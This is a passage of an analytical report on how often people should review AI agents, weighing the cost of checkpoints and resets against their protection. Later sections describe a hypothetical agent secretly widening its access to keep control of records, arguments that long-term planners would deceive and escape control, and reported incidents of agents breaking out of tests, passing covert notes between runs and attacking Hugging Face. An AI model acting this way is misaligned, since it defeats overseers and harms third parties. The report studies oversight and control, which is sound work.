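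The formula assumes that a fault the engineer misses once is never found. An engineer who tests the whole database at each checkpoint gets further chances to find it, so the formula somewhat understates the value of extra reviews. Shorter episodes might also raise c by making each review easier. None of these experiments both varied the interval between full reviews and counted the faults that people caught, so nobody knows how short the intervals can get before they do more harm than good.

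Attention may also fade when there is nothing to find. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had just seen the agent make a visible error fixed the next silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came between the visible error and the silent defect, they fixed it in one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop could be largely chance, but its direction fits the older research on complacency. This is a problem for frequent reviews of a reliable agent, since nearly all of them find nothing.

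A few thorough reviews are probably better than many quick ones for catching ordinary mistakes. An operator who needs short intervals between reviews for protection has to give the reviewers more time in total or find another way to do the routine checking.

### What automated checks can take over

Anthropic's automated check did far better than the company's testers on the commands they saw. It blocked 89 percent of them, including 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. The check's success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

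A clearly dangerous command is fairly easy to catch. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary programming mistakes, comparing 17 ways of building checks into the software around an agent across seven models and two sets of tasks. On their own, the agents rarely tested their changes. A recognisable check followed only 6 to 14 percent of the turns in which they edited something. Telling them at the start to test their work raised the share of tasks solved by less than four percentage points on average.

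Results were better with a critic, a separate model that starts with a fresh context, reads the task, runs its own tests and reports problems for the agent to fix. Critics raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one set and 3.9 to 6.6 on the other, and added at most 25 percent to the computing cost. Giving the critic the agent's full record as well as its changes helped on the first set but had mixed effects on the second.

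Reports and spreadsheets are harder to check because there is often no test to run. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each task ten times and then check the results against the source files. The model looked for evidence to resolve disagreements among the ten versions, and for evidence that all ten were wrong where they agreed. In one illustration, every version gives a company's revenue in dollars, although the source gives it in euros. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, 34 percent of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong, so an engineer should still check results on which several agents agree.

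Across five sets of tasks, this procedure raised the average score by about six points over a single attempt, though running ten attempts and checking takes far more computing. It also keeps a list of claims that the evidence could not confirm or refute. A human reviewer with limited time could start with that list.

Suppose a critic catches half of the faulty episodes in the migration, and the engineer catches 39 percent of those the critic misses. Together they catch about 70 percent, the rate assumed for the engineer alone in earlier sections. The 39 percent figure applies here because the silent defects in that experiment had already passed automatic checks. But a passed check may make people less careful. One participant said that when the tests and checks passed, they assumed the solution was correct. If the critic's approval lowered the engineer's own rate to 20 percent, the two would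 still catch 60 percent together, so the critic would be worth having. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show reviewers which requirements the checks have not tested, but they have not tried this.

Automated checks are weaker at judging what people want. When Anthropic's automated approver lets a dangerous action through, it has usually identified the danger correctly but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

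The reasons people interrupt an agent also show what they add. In Anthropic's study of agents in use, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of these stops). It stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such stops are a useful addition to checkpoints but cannot replace them, because the agent may not stop at the right moments.

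In the migration, a critic can test whether each script converts its records correctly. But the engineer has to ask the accounts department whether the company still needs the records of customers who have bought nothing for three years, because the scripts don't show this.

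## How much value is kept in practice

Checkpoints take up people's time whether or not the reviewer finds anything. Economists have modeled what an extra check costs a company, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often people step in during real work. Nobody seems to have compared agents with and without checkpoints on the same long jobs in a working company, so any estimate of how much usefulness is lost has to combine the theory with these figures.

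### Why companies let AI steps run together

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a sequence of steps that must all succeed. A person can do a step by hand. AI can also do the step and wait for a person to check the result, or pass its output straight to another AI step. A chain is a run of AI steps in which a person checks only the output of the last one. The model gives its cost in human time as

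expected human time = t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time a person needs to request the work and check it once, and each q is the chance that the AI gets one step right. If the result is wrong, the person asks for the whole chain again, and the division accounts for these repeats. Adding a step doesn't increase t, because the person still checks the chain only once per attempt, but it does make a repeat more likely.

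The main example is a data scientist whose job has five steps:

1. Define the business question.
2. Find the data.
3. Build the analysis.
4. Draft a report.
5. Present the findings.

The data scientist does steps 1 and 5 by hand. The AI does steps 2 to 4 as a chain, so the data scientist checks the report but not the data or the analysis separately. Demirer and colleagues give no numbers for this case, so suppose that requesting and checking any one piece takes 20 minutes and that the AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time. The data scientist could find the data by hand in 15 minutes, but would need hours for the analysis or the report.

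| How steps 2 to 4 get done | Human time |
|---|---|
| AI does all three, with a check after each | 67 minutes |
| The person finds the data, and AI does the other two with a check after each | 59 minutes |
| The person finds the data, and AI does the other two as a chain | 40 minutes |
| AI does all three as a chain | 27 minutes |

On its own, finding the data takes the data scientist 15 minutes by hand and 22 with AI. But having AI do it as part of the chain adds less than three minutes of the data scientist's time, because they have to check the report anyway. If the company required a check after every step, the data scientist would do best to find the data by hand, even though AI could have done it. They would spend 59 minutes in total, more than twice as long as without the rule.

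### What an extra checkpoint costs

An added checkpoint can add more time than one review takes, partly because half-finished work may be harder to check than the final product. If the company requires an hour-long check of the analysis, the total rises from 27 minutes to about 96. The increase is nine minutes longer than the check itself because the data or the analysis is wrong in 19 percent of attempts, and each new attempt needs another check.

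A check may also raise the cost of a job by requiring skills the job did not need before. In the model, a company pays one hourly rate for the whole job, based on all the skills it involves. Suppose a job needs skills worth 4 an hour and takes 10 hours, so it costs 40. An hour-long check that needs further skills worth 2 an hour raises the cost to 6 × 11, or 66. Of the extra 26, 6 is for the hour of checking and 20 is the added cost of having a more qualified person do the original 10 hours. The company could hire a separate reviewer instead, but it would then pay for the time the two people spend passing work between them.

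The same checkpoint can become far more expensive to keep as AI improves. In one of the paper's examples, a task has a short step that is hard for AI and needs a skilled person, and a long step that is simple for both. While the AI gets the simple step right less than about 77 percent of the time, it is cheapest to have a person do the hard step, and the total cost is at least 12.5. Above that threshold, it is cheaper to have AI do both steps and a less skilled person check the end result. The total cost then falls towards 2 as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

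Suppose a rule requires a person to do or check the hard step. At 77 percent the rule costs nothing, since the company would have used a person anyway. At 95 percent the work costs 12.1 with the rule and 2.9 without it. A company might therefore accept the checkpoint for years and then find, after one or two new models, that it accounts for three-quarters of the bill.

The same expression favours long chains in the migration. The engineer would do about 3.3 reviews on average with one review at the end, counting reviews of repeated attempts, and about 11.3 with ten checkpoints. The square-root formula for spacing reviews favoured much shorter intervals because it also counted the agent's repeated work, while the chain model counts only human time. The chain model becomes the better description as computing gets cheaper relative to engineers.

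But in the model, the person always recognises a bad result. Reviewers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39 percent of the silent defects, and a well-written report can hide a faulty analysis. The model leaves out the losses from faults that get through, so it probably overstates what a company saves by checking only at the end.

How much time a checkpoint adds also depends on where people already take part in the job. Demirer and colleagues note that a lecturer can hand AI the research, slides and examples as one block, while a tutor's preparation alternates with questions to the student, so long chains of AI steps rarely form. In their numerical example, each step takes a person 5 units of time by hand, or 1 unit to request from AI and check, and AI can reliably do only half the steps, the easy ones. A ten-step job takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate,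 and 26 if the easy steps come first and form a chain that is checked once. Requiring a person to check every AI step would add no time to the alternating job but would raise the other from 26 units to 30.

### Three tests on job data

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues used O*NET, a US database that breaks 872 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They added human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up and Anthropic's data on which tasks people do with Claude. O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so they used GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible sequence.

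Their first prediction was that AI tasks would come in runs. The average run was short, at 1.45 tasks, but clearly longer than the runs in 1,000 versions of the data with the tasks shuffled.

They also predicted that AI would do less in occupations where the suitable tasks are scattered. Among occupations with the same share of suitable tasks, a 10-point increase in their percentage measure of scatter was associated with a drop of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI. They found no clear effect when they used a stricter definition of suitable tasks, perhaps because it covered only 14 percent of all tasks.

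The third test compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was also done with AI. The difference shrank to around 5 points when the comparison included only related occupations or tasks of the same detailed type. In these narrower comparisons, whether a task two places away was done with AI made almost no difference.

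These results fit the theory, but they are fairly weak evidence for it. Different prompts produced noticeably different task sequences, and the team does not claim that one AI task causes the next. The data also cover only Claude, and a task counts as manual if Anthropic withheld all its conversations for privacy. But if using AI for one task does make people more likely to use it for neighbouring tasks, a mandatory checkpoint could lead them to go back to doing some of the adjacent steps themselves. The company's record of review hours would not include that loss.

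### How often researchers step in

The most detailed figures on long, supervised tasks come from an AI company's own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

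These interventions differ from checkpoints because the researchers stepped in when they chose to, and the agents did not stop and wait for them. The figure also doesn't show how many of the tasks would have succeeded without help. Researchers presumably intervene most when something looks wrong, so their help may have rescued many of these tasks, but some interventions may only have changed a detail the researcher disliked.

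OpenAI published a second report in November, with estimates of how often agents finished a task without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If half of the successes on longer tasks in October still involved human intervention, agents and people together would have finished about 70 percent of those tasks, twice as many as the agents finished alone. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. But it suggests that human help can add a lot of value to work of this length, although it also takes time.

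The rates in the table are much lower than those in METR's tests, where the best models complete week-long tasks about half the time. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, and researchers may intervene in a run that would have succeeded anyway, so it doesn't count as an unassisted success.

The table may also reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If an agent's failure rate is constant and it finishes 46 percent of tasks of one length, it should finish about 21 percent of tasks twice as long. OpenAI's agents finished 35 percent of the longer tasks. They may cope well with longer work, but the same pattern would appear if researchers delegated long tasks only when they expected them to go well. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not be the only reason for the rise since March.

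The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A single review interval for both would probably interrupt the monitoring too often or the coding too rarely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

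OpenAI's researchers think agents are valuable even when they need help. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of those interviewed also complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of value, but these suggest that agents can be useful even when people have to supervise them.

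Close supervision is getting harder, though. In October, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had, on average, a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

Anthropic uses a looser measure. The Rundown AI reports that the company estimated Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made only that decision, and the company lost very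 little of the agent's speed.

### Conversations, single requests and deployed agents

Comparing two ways of using the same model also gives some idea of how much people add. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The sample dates from November 2025 and mostly involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the API, Claude succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, compared with about 19 hours on Claude.ai. In METR's tests, the figure for Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours.

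Anthropic attributes the difference from METR's results partly to how people use chat, where they can break a large task into smaller steps and correct Claude as it goes. API use is mostly automated, so there is less opportunity for this. If human involvement explained the entire difference between chat and the API, it would be increasing the length of the tasks Claude can handle more than fivefold.

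They almost certainly extend it by less than that. People bring Claude tasks they expect it to handle, and chat users bring different tasks than businesses do. Claude also judged its own success and estimated how long each task would take a person. In a chat, it may count one piece of a large task as a success even though the user still had to put the pieces together. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) adds that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response, so differences between users may explain some of the gap.

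A fivefold difference in the length of tasks Claude can handle need not mean a large difference in value. Anthropic estimated how much Claude could add to US productivity growth if people adopted it widely. The estimate was 1.8 percentage points a year before accounting for failed tasks. Accounting for them lowered it to 1.2 points using success rates from Claude.ai and 1.0 using those from the API, where tasks are typically harder. Most of the work in the sample is probably short enough for Claude to do reasonably well in both settings, and human guidance matters most for the longest tasks.

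*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68 percent of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74 percent of the systems depend mainly on people to evaluate the results. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) describes the research as a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 detailed case studies, and notes that developers deliberately limit their agents' autonomy to keep them reliable.

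So a product can still be useful with short episodes, at least for the companies in this survey. The survey cannot show how much more those companies would earn from longer runs. It also leaves out companies that needed long runs, found the agents too unreliable and never deployed them. For such companies, a limit of ten steps might remove nearly all the value. The limits also reflect what developers trusted agents to do in 2025, before most of the progress in METR's and OpenAI's figures.

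### What long runs add

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that by July 2026, AI systems could complete week-long programming tasks. In the best-documented cases of long work with little human involvement, a person set up an automatic way to check the work before the agents began.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how sixteen instances of Claude wrote a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Each session began with a fresh context, so the project was in effect a long series of resets without a person at the checkpoints. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests that told the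 agents whether they were making progress. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and the agents could not get much further.

This case suggests that short episodes can still produce a large result if tests and files carry the work from one episode to the next. The most time-consuming part of a limit would have been the human reviews. Even ten minutes of review after each of the 2,000 sessions would have taken about 330 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

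*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) is a case study of how people guided agents researching chip-design software. The researchers sometimes suggested a technical direction. One suggestion led to a useful method, while another did not improve the results. They also stopped agents from restricting a theorem to make it easy to prove when the restricted version no longer addressed the original problem. A test might not catch this, because the restricted theorem could still be correct.

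The agents also checked too much. In one project, 4 of the 16 interventions the study describes cut back reviews or other procedures. The agents and the software that organised them sometimes required another audit before continuing. An operator who adds a check after every fault could create the same problem, and a person at a checkpoint may occasionally help most by removing a check.

Long runs can also save a great deal of time, even on small jobs. Clark describes robot-programming tasks that took people working with AI models 181 minutes. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. It failed to move a ball back to its starting position, which people had also found difficult. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the people may have had an older model. But a person who spent ten minutes reviewing Claude's work would still have had the results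 in about a ninth of the time. Most of the time saved came from keeping people out of the individual steps, and a single review at the end would lose little of it.

The clearest case of human guidance that diminished as the work went on is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it in November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library,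 Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Compulsory human reviews would have caused little disruption early in this project, because Alpöge was already guiding the approach. Near the end, they would have delayed the work while a person tried to follow an argument they could no longer understand and the computer could check better. However, few projects have such a complete automatic check, and people hear about successful long runs much more often than failed ones.

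Errors can also spread in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that relied on it. The company revised fourteen more manuscripts the same day as the withdrawals. As with the misread date column, a review before the dependent work began could have saved some of the effort.

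### An early cap on conversation length

On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with the chatbot it had added to its Bing search engine that month. In long conversations, the chatbot's replies had sometimes been hostile or included declarations of love for the user. The new limits were five turns per conversation and 50 turns per user per day, with one question and its answer counting as a turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared its context. Microsoft said on its Bing blog that long sessions could confuse the model, and that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns.

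In this report's terms, the cap was a reset with no handover and no reviewer. It quickly dealt with a problem that appeared mostly in long conversations. Most users lost little because they rarely reached the limit. The cap mainly affected the minority who wanted long conversations, and many of them asked Microsoft to bring those back. Microsoft raised the cap to six turns after four days, and to 30 by June.

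This case is weak evidence about agents that work for days, and Microsoft changed the system as well as the cap. But it shows how an average can hide a loss of usefulness. A company that runs mostly short tasks could truthfully report that a limit had almost no effect, even if the few people doing long tasks lost most of the system's usefulness.

### Would competition remove the checkpoints?

Even a limit that sacrifices little usefulness gives no protection if companies abandon it to keep up with their rivals. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, warned that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks "or risk being outcompeted".

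The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed in a mid-2025 article for Understanding AI, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. Lee thinks AI can do routine work while people make the higher-level decisions, and that organisations will keep most of the benefit. He accepts that approving every action works poorly, and he soon gave Claude Code blanket permission for many common commands.

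Lee's alternative is to restrict what an agent can reach and review its work before using it. Each copy of an agent can work in a separate, closed environment that contains only what its task requires. If the result is bad, the user deletes the copy and starts again. Software companies already have ways to review changes, test them, release them to a few users first and undo them. Lee expects programmers to have more time for reviews as AI writes more of the code.

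Lee also argues that speed matters less than Bengio and Hinton suppose. An AI system might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months or years. If construction takes a year, a week spent reviewing the design lengthens the project by only about 2 percent. The review may also improve the factory, because managers often discover what they forgot to ask for when they see a proposal, however clever its designer. Banks and hospitals already accept slow procedures that make them less productive, because a serious mistake would be worse.

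This is convincing for work that ends in a slow physical process or carries heavy legal penalties, but less so when the work is both done and used inside computers. If the agent needs four hours to run the migration and each of the ten reviews takes an hour, including the wait for the engineer, the project takes 14 hours instead of four. That delay hardly matters to a company that migrates one database, but a company that runs hundreds of AI experiments, each depending on the last, would fall behind a rival that skipped the reviews.

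Lee's proposal also depends on the AI staying inside its closed environment and on reviewers judging its work correctly. One reader replied that a sufficiently capable system could break out or persuade people to approve its plans. Lee says in the article that he does not really believe in superintelligence, so part of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Part of his case is already in doubt for existing systems, because OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

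In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen gave a more general reason to expect limits to erode. A tool AI only answers questions or makes recommendations, and a person decides what to do with its output. Gwern argued that agents would be more valuable because they do not have to wait for that person, and more capable because a system that can choose its own experiments, data and calculations learns more from them. On this view, users have a lasting incentive to turn tools into agents, even if the developer never intended it. With checkpoints, a user could write a short program that approves every request to continue.

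Recent usage data give this view some support. Anthropic found that coding work keeps moving from conversations on Claude.ai to more automated use through the API. Within Claude.ai, the share of conversations in which users delegate a task rose from 41 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in August. But it fell to 45 percent in November, when working with Claude step by step was again more common. People seem to choose how much to supervise based on the task, and they still want some supervision for many tasks.

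OpenAI has sometimes taken precautions that disrupted its own work, despite competition. After the July incident, it shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it restricted its strongest model, Astra, to more secure environments because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by a further 59 percent the following week, but OpenAI's researchers used the freed computers for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline.

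The company therefore kept most of its computers busy, although it isn't clear how much the replacement work was worth. Similarly, if a limit on episode length covered only the most capable agents, some of the work could move to weaker agents that weren't limited. This would reduce the loss of usefulness, but it might or might not be safer.

These precautions followed a serious incident, whereas Bengio and Hinton's warning concerns limits that companies have to maintain when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share some of their concern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Checkpoints would reduce usefulness just as much under a rule that binds every competitor, but no company would lose customers to a rival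 by using them.

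## What short episodes take away from a system with its own plans

A company whose agents rarely make mistakes has little reason to review them often, unless it worries that an agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. Short episodes don't remove those aims, but they give the agent fewer opportunities to act on them. How much this helps depends on what a hidden plan needs to work.

### What a hidden plan needs

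Suppose the agent in the migration is trying to keep control of the customer records after the project ends. Early on, it gives one of its scripts more access than the script needs. Much later, it checks whether anyone has reduced that access. Near the end, it makes the billing software depend on the script, so that the script is hard to remove. A careless agent might do any of these things by accident, and a reviewer who saw only one of them would have little reason to be suspicious.

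Such a plan needs time, because its steps happen at different stages of the project. It needs memory, because the agent has to know what it did earlier and why. It needs feedback, in this case on whether anyone objected to the extra access. It also needs actions that nobody examines closely, because an engineer who understood the purpose of the access would remove it.

| What the plan needs | After a pause | After a reset |
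|---|---|---|
| Time | The plan is delayed but can continue | The plan continues only if the next instance takes it up |
| Memory | Intact | Gone, apart from the handover and the files |
| Feedback | Intact | The next instance sees the results but may not know what they were for |
| Unexamined actions | At most one episode's worth at a time | At most one episode's worth at a time |

A pause directly removes only the long stretches of unexamined work. It also gives the agent some feedback, because the engineer's comments show what the engineer looks at. A reset removes the agent's memory as well, so the agent can't make much use of feedback.

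The protection from review grows with the number of checkpoints the plan has to pass. If each review exposes the plan with probability r, independently of the others, then

chance that the plan survives k checkpoints = (1 − r)ᵏ

Even poor reviews can add up to real protection against a long plan. If r, the chance that a review catches the plan, is 10 percent, a plan that fits between two checkpoints survives its single review 90 percent of the time, while one that spans all ten checkpoints survives 35 percent of the time. If reviewers did as well as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, the longer plan would survive 23 percent of the time.

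These figures are optimistic because the reviews are not independent. An engineer who doesn't think to ask about access permissions at the first checkpoint probably won't at the ninth either, so in the extreme case ten reviews expose no more than a single review would.

### The case for limiting horizons

Some researchers would go much further than checkpoints. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They first consider agents trained to maximise a reward over a long period. Because people control how the reward reaches the agent, a capable agent has an incentive to remove them from the process if it can. They argue that long-term planners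 in general also have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

Its second premise is that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. A capable system that recognises a test has a reason to behave well during it, and a test realistic enough to draw out harmful behaviour could give the system a real opportunity to do harm. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Michael Cohen was a fellow, describes these as systems "that cannot be safely tested".

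Limiting how long a long-term planning agent can run leaves its planning intact, unlike a ban on building such agents. If Bengio and colleagues are right, checkpoints are a fallback for cases where somebody has built one anyway, perhaps without knowing it. A ban would also lose much more usefulness, because companies would have to give up all the work that requires a long-term planner.

The position paper *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes a standard closer to the review interval. This standard is attractive in practice because an inspector can count an agent's actions in a log without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve, but a short sequence of actions can do more damage than a long one.

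The more optimistic case for short horizons is that people may not need long-running agents to get most of what they want from AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which advanced AI consists of many services that perform particular tasks, including developing new services. *AI services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need to know a lot about history, science and engineering. An agent trained and used in separate episodes would also qualify.

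Drexler argues that even high-level engineering design divides into subtasks that don't require an agent with goals of its own. He argues that human oversight adds value to such work instead of impeding it, because the clients know what they want and have to choose among the designs. He also expects competition to give companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. But he thinks AI services that do such subtasks would reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it, and that people could use them to build dangerous agents.

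*Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler's update, applies the idea to language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. However, today's services often have more in common than he originally imagined. A company may use the same model to write the migration scripts, test them and summarise the results. These are three bounded tasks, but any tendencies the model has will be present in all three.

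The experiments on divided work also limit this optimism. A company using a services approach would give up the most in debugging and research planning, where long-running agents are most attractive.

### Does skill at long tasks bring its own goals?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that an AI can be good at long tasks without also being dangerous. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he gives large, novel engineering projects as an example of such tasks. He says a system "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioural sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A long project constantly produces unexpected obstacles, so a system that reliably finishes such projects must be good at getting around obstacles. Soares therefore treats the skill and the wanting as more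 or less the same thing, and writes that imagining one without the other is "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

Soares opened the post by apologising for being vague, and the replies focused on how much his claim covers. One commenter agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thought the link to long tasks was overstated. Another compared a language-model agent to an employee who thinks only about today's work while a manager with longer-term aims keeps redirecting them. This arrangement could complete a long project even though the employee has no lasting goal. A defender of Soares answered that a system that wants whatever its instructions say would be very safe, but would still count as wanting things.

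So the two sides disagree less about whether capable agents will be persistent than about where their goals come from and how long they last. Starting a fresh instance with a new assignment removes a goal that came only from the old assignment, but the fresh instance will still have any goals the model learned in training.

Agents can now finish week-long tasks, so there is some evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that broke out of a test environment, and reports that they rarely gave up even when their tasks seemed impossible. That persistence counts as wanting in Soares's sense. But most of them persisted in trying to pass the test they had been given, which the critics could also have predicted. The incident shows that an assigned goal can be dangerous enough on its own, but it doesn't show whether the model had any goal that would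 outlast the assignment.

If Soares is right, an agent good enough to do the whole migration is also persistent during every 24-step episode. The operator could instead use a model that can manage only short pieces. That might be safer, but the engineer would have to do the long-range planning that made the better agent worth using.

### Some harm is quick

An obvious objection to short episodes is that an agent may not need long to do harm. In the incident OpenAI describes, agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the decisive stage took under 13 hours. An engineer who reviewed the agents' work once a day could easily have discovered it only after it was over.

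The activity that led up to it lasted much longer. This table combines dates from OpenAI's post and its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did the work stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first note for other agents during a training run | No |
| Late May | An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity | No |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff investigated | No, the staff on call decided this was unnecessary |
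| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage and found that agents had compromised an internal service | Yes, until 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reached the internet and then Hugging Face's systems | No |
| 19 July | Another alert led to a wider investigation | Yes |

The compromise of Hugging Face began on 11 July, sixty days after the first note. That period covers many separate runs, so it doesn't measure how long any one agent worked, but it did give people time to intervene. On two occasions somebody looked closely at what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

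The investigation on 27 June was in effect an unplanned checkpoint. Staff traced the activity to the right test and let it continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May. Reviewers, like agents, can lose context between checkpoints, and a shorter interval would not have fixed that.

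In most of the company's other known cases, nobody intervened for a long time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest entries are all from June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a separate case in which researchers documented agents' activity on a German wiki, which went back to mid-May and reportedly included more than 15,000 edits. Even weekly reviews would have given people a chance to notice these cases much sooner, provided the reviewers read the right records.

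For the quick part of an attack, operators need safeguards that act during an episode. They can restrict access, require approval for irreversible actions, and have a monitor stop the agent automatically when it detects something suspicious. OpenAI adopted an automatic stopping rule after the incident. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and that work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. In June, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. An automatic stopping rule interrupts very little useful work if false alarms are rare.

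### A plan can fit inside one episode

Another objection is that planning takes little time. A model can plan the whole migration before it takes the first step, and a review interval counted in steps does not limit how much it thinks between steps. 24 steps that would take a person four hours may also take an agent less than an hour.

A plan is harmless until something carries it out. If the agent does so within one episode, it can use only the access it has then, and the engineer can still undo reversible changes afterwards. If the plan takes several episodes, it has to get past several reviews. Limiting episode length therefore doesn't prevent planning, but it rules out some plans and makes others riskier for the agent. The remaining danger is a harmful plan that the agent can finish before the next review.

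An agent keeps its plan through a pause, and even after a reset the next instance may form the same plan again. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which suggests that copies of a model often respond alike to the same situation. A fresh instance will probably come up with the same plan if it follows naturally from the task and the available access, but a plan that depends on something unusual the agent found at step 90 is much easier to erase.

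Resets therefore give the least protection when the temptation is built into the task. If the migration instructions reward the agent for passing a test it cannot honestly pass, every new instance will face the same temptation. The engineer has to correct the task, or at least let the agent report that it cannot be done.

### Separate episodes can add up

The most serious objection to relying on resets is that separate runs can behave like one long run. Information can pass between them through handover notes or through files that one instance changes and another reads. Copies of a model also share dispositions, so they may continue each other's work without exchanging messages.

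OpenAI intended many of its agents' runs to be separate, but agents left notes in a shared system, and others found them and continued from there. Repairs in early July removed the notes, but by 8 July agents had found a new place to leave them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and the research firm Redwood Research later identified 1,200 agents that had communicated this way, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Limiting the length of each run would have achieved little without also controlling what agents could pass between runs.

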